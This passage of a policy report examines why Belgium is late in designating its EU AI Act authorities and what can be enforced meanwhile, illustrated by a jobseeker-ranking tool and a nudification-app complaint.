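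| What needs checking | Who could examine it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's documentation, training data and error rates | BIPT, as residual authority | BIPT has no designation yet |
| Human oversight and correct use by the service | BIPT or a regional body | Whether a federal regulator may supervise a regional service at its core task |
| Jobseekers' personal data | GBA or, in Flanders, the Flemish supervisory commission (VTC) | How the two divide cases |
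| Discrimination | Unia or, for Flemish matters, VMRI | How they get AI Act documents before Belgium appoints a market surveillance authority |

If the service bought the tool, BIPT could investigate the supplier as it would any other manufacturer. The federal claim would be most sensitive if the service built the tool itself, because the service would then be both provider and deployer, and BIPT would be carrying out product checks on a regional public body.

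The courts have already considered who may supervise the use of personal data. In judgment 26/2023 of 16 February 2023, the Constitutional Court accepted that Regions and Communities may create their own data supervisors for matters within their powers, as the Vlaamse overheid notes in a draft decree on the VTC. But the Market Court, the Brussels court that hears appeals against regulators, had confirmed a decision by the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit (GBA) that it alone supervised compliance with the GDPR at the time. In an opinion on a Flemish decree, the GBA asked whether the two sides first needed a cooperation agreement.

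The dispute continued in 2025, when the MP Christoph D'Haese insisted in a Chamber committee debate that the Constitutional Court had upheld the VTC, which an opponent had questioned (D'Haese, 2025, *Beleidsnota van de minister van Modernisering van de overheid*). Another MP welcomed the minister's plan to meet the Flemish bodies and agree on working methods. In August 2026, the GBA again argued that a cooperation agreement was necessary, both for enforcement cases and for Belgium's position in the EDPB (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit, 2026, *Advies nr. 185/2026 van 27 augustus 2026*).

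A Flemish jobseeker who suspects that the tool misused her data can complain now, but she may first have to find out whether the GBA or the VTC will take the case. If she suspects that it ranked her lower because of her origin, she would normally go to VMRI, while a jobseeker in Wallonia would go to Unia.

Penalties are uncertain too. Belgian law generally exempts public authorities from GDPR fines, so a privacy supervisor could order the service to stop using the tool but probably could not fine it. If lawmakers allow AI Act fines against public bodies in the implementing law, they will also have to decide whether BIPT, a federal regulator, may fine a regional employment service.

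## Why is the designation late, and what can be enforced meanwhile?

On 1 December 2026 Belgium was sixteen months past the deadline for appointing its AI Act authorities. Digital Minister Vanessa Matz attributes the delay to the number of authorities Belgium has to appoint. That explains part of the delay, but several countries with a similar system appointed theirs long ago. Companies must still obey the Act, and other bodies can deal with some of the harm from AI, but no Belgian authority can yet fine anyone under the Act.

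### From August 2025 to December 2026

Most EU member states were late at first. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* showed that one week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. The study placed Belgium among the countries without public information, although the coalition agreement had already named BIPT. After the deadline, Claeys & Engels noted that Belgium had no penalty rules either.

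By March 2026, eight countries had an entry on the European Commission's list of single points of contact, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In mid-April the Commission still had only a dash next to Belgium. A dash alone is weak evidence, because Denmark and Finland also had one and their laws were already in force. But the Commission also lists authorities whose designation is pending, as it did for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, and it did not list BIPT even as pending.

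In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority. It classed Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece as "unclear".

Political pressure grew in the autumn as the ban on "nudification" apps approached. On 30 September, the Austrian Greens in the European Parliament announced that 119 members had signed a letter calling for effective enforcement from 2 December (Grüne, 2026). *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, made a similar appeal to member states a few days later.

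A second letter followed in November, with 81 signatories from the green, left, liberal and social democratic groups. Its initiators, Lena Schilling and Kim van Sparrentak, summarised it in Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026). The signatories want the Commission to look for banned apps itself instead of waiting for complaints, and to extend its proceedings against Meta to advertisements for such apps. They also want the Commission to act against member states that have not named an authority.

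Schilling said that only Austria, Belgium and Croatia were still in that position. If so, Bulgaria, Estonia and Greece had left the group since June. The other 24 countries may not all have working supervision, because a government can name an authority before parliament gives it any powers.

### How far the draft law has got

A Belgian government bill normally starts as a preliminary draft, which the Council of Ministers approves. The Council of State then gives an opinion on the draft's legal quality, ministers revise the text, and the government submits it to the Chamber. A committee examines the bill before the full Chamber votes.

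As of 1 December, the Chamber's vote on the draft law had no date, according to The Brussels Times. The newspaper gave no dates for the government's approval or the Council of State's opinion. Its wording leaves unclear whether the bill is waiting for a committee or ministers have yet to submit it.

### Does the minister's explanation hold up?

Matz's point about the extra legal work is plausible, since each authority has its own statute, investigative powers and appeal procedure.

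The Dutch case best supports her argument. State Secretary Aerdts explained the Dutch plan in a letter of 20 April 2026, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The plan has ten market surveillance authorities, including separate ones for different courts. Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the law would probably be late. The remaining steps included a six-week public consultation, a feasibility test by every proposed authority, advice from the Council of State and votes in both houses of parliament.

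Other countries with several authorities were much faster. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline. Slovenia followed in November 2025 with five notifying authorities, and Finland in January 2026 with four. Ireland appointed 15 market surveillance authorities in 2025, but it used a ministerial regulation, which needs no vote in parliament, so comparing Belgium with Ireland is less fair to Belgium.

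Giving one regulator most of the work does not guarantee speed either. Germany chose its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, but its law took effect only on 29 July 2026, as Telecompaper reported in *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The cabinet had adopted the bill on 10 February, so both houses of parliament dealt with it in under six months, even though Germany, like Belgium, has to involve its regions.

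The Belgian bill on the Data Act is the most awkward case for Matz because it appoints only BIPT, yet the government approved the preliminary draft more than six months after most of the Data Act had started to apply. In the January 2026 policy note from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Jean-Luc Crucke wrote that BIPT and FPS Economy had prepared the legal changes for the Data Act. For the AI Act, he wrote only that BIPT was preparing for its role.

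So the number of authorities can explain some of the sixteen months, but probably not all of them. The federal government also took office only half a year before the deadline, and it shares powers with the Regions and Communities. Sharing powers is not decisive, though, because Luxembourg has no regions to consult and introduced its bill in December 2024, yet its Conseil d'État (2026) was still advising on the text in July 2026.

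Matz also said Belgium had informed the Commission of its planned structure. This may help relations with the Commission, but a plan does not satisfy Article 70, which requires the authorities to exist.

### Could the Commission take Belgium to court?

The Commission warns on its website that it may open infringement proceedings against a state that has not designated a market surveillance authority. It does not seem to have opened any against Belgium by late November 2026, when the 81 MEPs were still asking for them and Schilling accused it of standing by.

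The threat of infringement proceedings is mainly political, because they would not lead to a fine quickly. The Commission first sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, and it can go to the Court of Justice if the state still does not comply. The Court can impose a fine in its first judgment when a state fails to report how it has transposed a directive, but the AI Act is a regulation. The Commission would therefore normally need to win one judgment against Belgium and, if Belgium did not comply, return to the Court for a second judgment imposing the fine.

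### What the gap blocks

BIPT cannot use the AI Act to inspect a provider, demand its training data, order a system off the market or impose a fine. Other countries have been able to enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties since 2 August 2026 if they have an authority with the necessary powers.

A company that breaks the AI Act now but stops before the Belgian law takes effect would probably never face a Belgian fine, because the Belgian Constitution allows no penalty without a law and the Act leaves the penalty rules to the member states. If the company continued after the law took effect, BIPT could order it to stop and fine it for what it did from that date.

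People can write to BIPT about an AI system, but BIPT has no duty to handle the letter as a complaint under Article 85. Belgium also has no contact point through which it can ask the AI Office for an investigation.

The lack of a notifying authority is a bigger problem for Belgian laboratories than for Belgian manufacturers, who can use a notified body in another member state because its certificates are valid throughout the EU. However, if a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check, the market surveillance authority must do it under Article 43, so the manufacturer cannot use a private laboratory abroad.

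### The missing sandbox

The AI regulatory sandbox, due by 2 August 2027, also depends on the implementing law, because the Act makes the competent authorities responsible for setting it up.

There was little progress by the spring of 2026. At a meeting of national and European parliamentarians on 15 April, Dieter Keuten, an opposition MP for Vlaams Belang, said that Belgian policymakers had mainly promised to study sandboxes and had produced no tangible results (Keuten, 2026, *Échange interparlementaire*). He has an interest in criticising the government, but none of the official plans for BIPT describes a working sandbox.

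BIPT could help companies test products informally without waiting for the law, but without powers under the AI Act it could not promise them the protection from fines that a formal sandbox offers. In a sandbox, a company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be given administrative fines under the Act for breaches that occur there.

Belgium could save time by sharing a sandbox with another country. Van Sparrentak recommended this at the April meeting, and a Portuguese member supported it because AI policy experts are scarce. Portugal had also chosen its telecoms regulator, which in his view still lacked the necessary expertise. Belgium could face the same problem, since BIPT has a similar background.

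### What still works

The late Belgian law does not suspend anyone's duties, and Aerdts told the Dutch parliament the same about the Dutch delay. A company that fails to comply because the law is late also risks action in Germany or Denmark if it sells the same system there.

The AI Office can act without a Belgian designation against the systems it supervises, even if the people harmed live in Belgium.

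Existing regulators can also act under the laws they already enforce. Aerdts gave the example of the Dutch consumer authority, which can intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers. In Belgium, the Economic Inspection and the data protection authority (GBA) can do the same in their own fields, but failure to label a deepfake may go unpunished if it breaks no other law.

Belgian law also lets people sue for compensation when somebody wrongfully causes them harm, and a breach of a directly applicable ban could support such a claim. But lawsuits are a poor replacement for routine checks, because the claimant would have to pay for the case and prove how the system works without help from an AI inspector.

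### Example: a complaint about a nudification app

Suppose a student in Liège finds a fake nude of herself on social media in mid-December 2026. A classmate made it by uploading her holiday photo to an app. The app determines who can enforce the ban.

| Who provides the app | Who enforces the ban | What the Belgian gap changes |
|---|---|---|
| A company that also trained the AI model | AI Office | Little, because it can act without BIPT |
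| An EU start-up using another company's model | National authorities | No Belgian authority can act, but one in another member state might |
| An anonymous operator outside the EU | Mostly national authorities | BIPT would struggle to reach it even with full powers |

If the start-up also offers its app in Germany, the student could complain to the Federal Network Agency, the central complaints body there. Article 85 does not require complainants to live in the country, but the agency might not give priority to a complaint from Liège.

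The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a classmate who creates fake intimate images privately would normally have to answer under criminal law. Euronews (2026), however, describes the ban as covering users who create such images as well as developers.

The student can go to the police now. In Belgium, sexual images of minors are illegal whether or not AI produced them. Belgian criminal law also punishes sharing sexual images without consent, though how well that offence fits a fake image of an adult may depend on the facts. An EU directive on violence against women requires Belgium to make publishing such manipulated images a crime by 14 June 2027. She can also ask a judge for an urgent order to remove the image.

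She can report the image to the social network and, if it does not respond properly, complain to BIPT under the Digital Services Act. BIPT would usually pass a complaint about a foreign platform to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. That could lead to action on the image or on advertisements for the app, but the app would remain available.

The GBA could do more about the app. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so the GBA could order the operator to stop processing such photos. If the operator obeyed, the order could effectively end the service in Belgium. But in September 2025 the Constitutional Court annulled part of the legal basis for the GBA's complaints procedure, while keeping the old rules in effect until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

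The government submitted a repair bill on 9 November 2026 and asked the Chamber to treat it as urgent (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 3 décembre 2017 portant création*, 2026). If the bill is late, the student will still have the right to complain under the GDPR, but there could be disputes about how the GBA may handle her case.

These routes mostly begin after the harm, and they rely on the victim to find the image. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22 members, they found pages with links to AI generation tools next to the politician's biography or portrait.

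Shultz and colleagues also point out that neither the Digital Services Act nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removing such images, while new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. The strongest EU duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. This makes it important to act against the tools themselves, which no authority in Belgium supervises under the AI Act. Because so much of the harm occurs on these sites, designating BIPT would solve only part of the problem.

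### Why the postponed duties make some of the delay less harmful

The delay does less damage where the rules do not yet apply. The high-risk duties for listed uses start in December 2027, and until then even a fully staffed BIPT could not fine the maker of a CV-sorting program for breaching the data quality rules. The same is true of the other fields listed in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and border management.

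The Dutch government made this argument in April 2026, when Aerdts admitted that the law would be late but noted that some of the Act's dates would probably move back too. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk duties, so the argument is sound for hiring tools and medical devices.

Postponing the high-risk duties does not help Belgium with the older bans, such as the one on social scoring, or with the transparency duties, because these already apply. The nudification ban is the clearest case, because lawmakers added it in the same amendment as the postponement. Belgium cannot enforce these rules itself until it has an authority.

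Belgium cannot safely use all the extra time even for high-risk systems. After the law takes effect, BIPT has to recruit specialists and agree on working methods with the other regulators. Laboratories need approval before they can assess products, and manufacturers need certificates before the duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. If the law comes late in 2027, companies could face the first high-risk duties before they can ask their Belgian supervisor how it interprets them.
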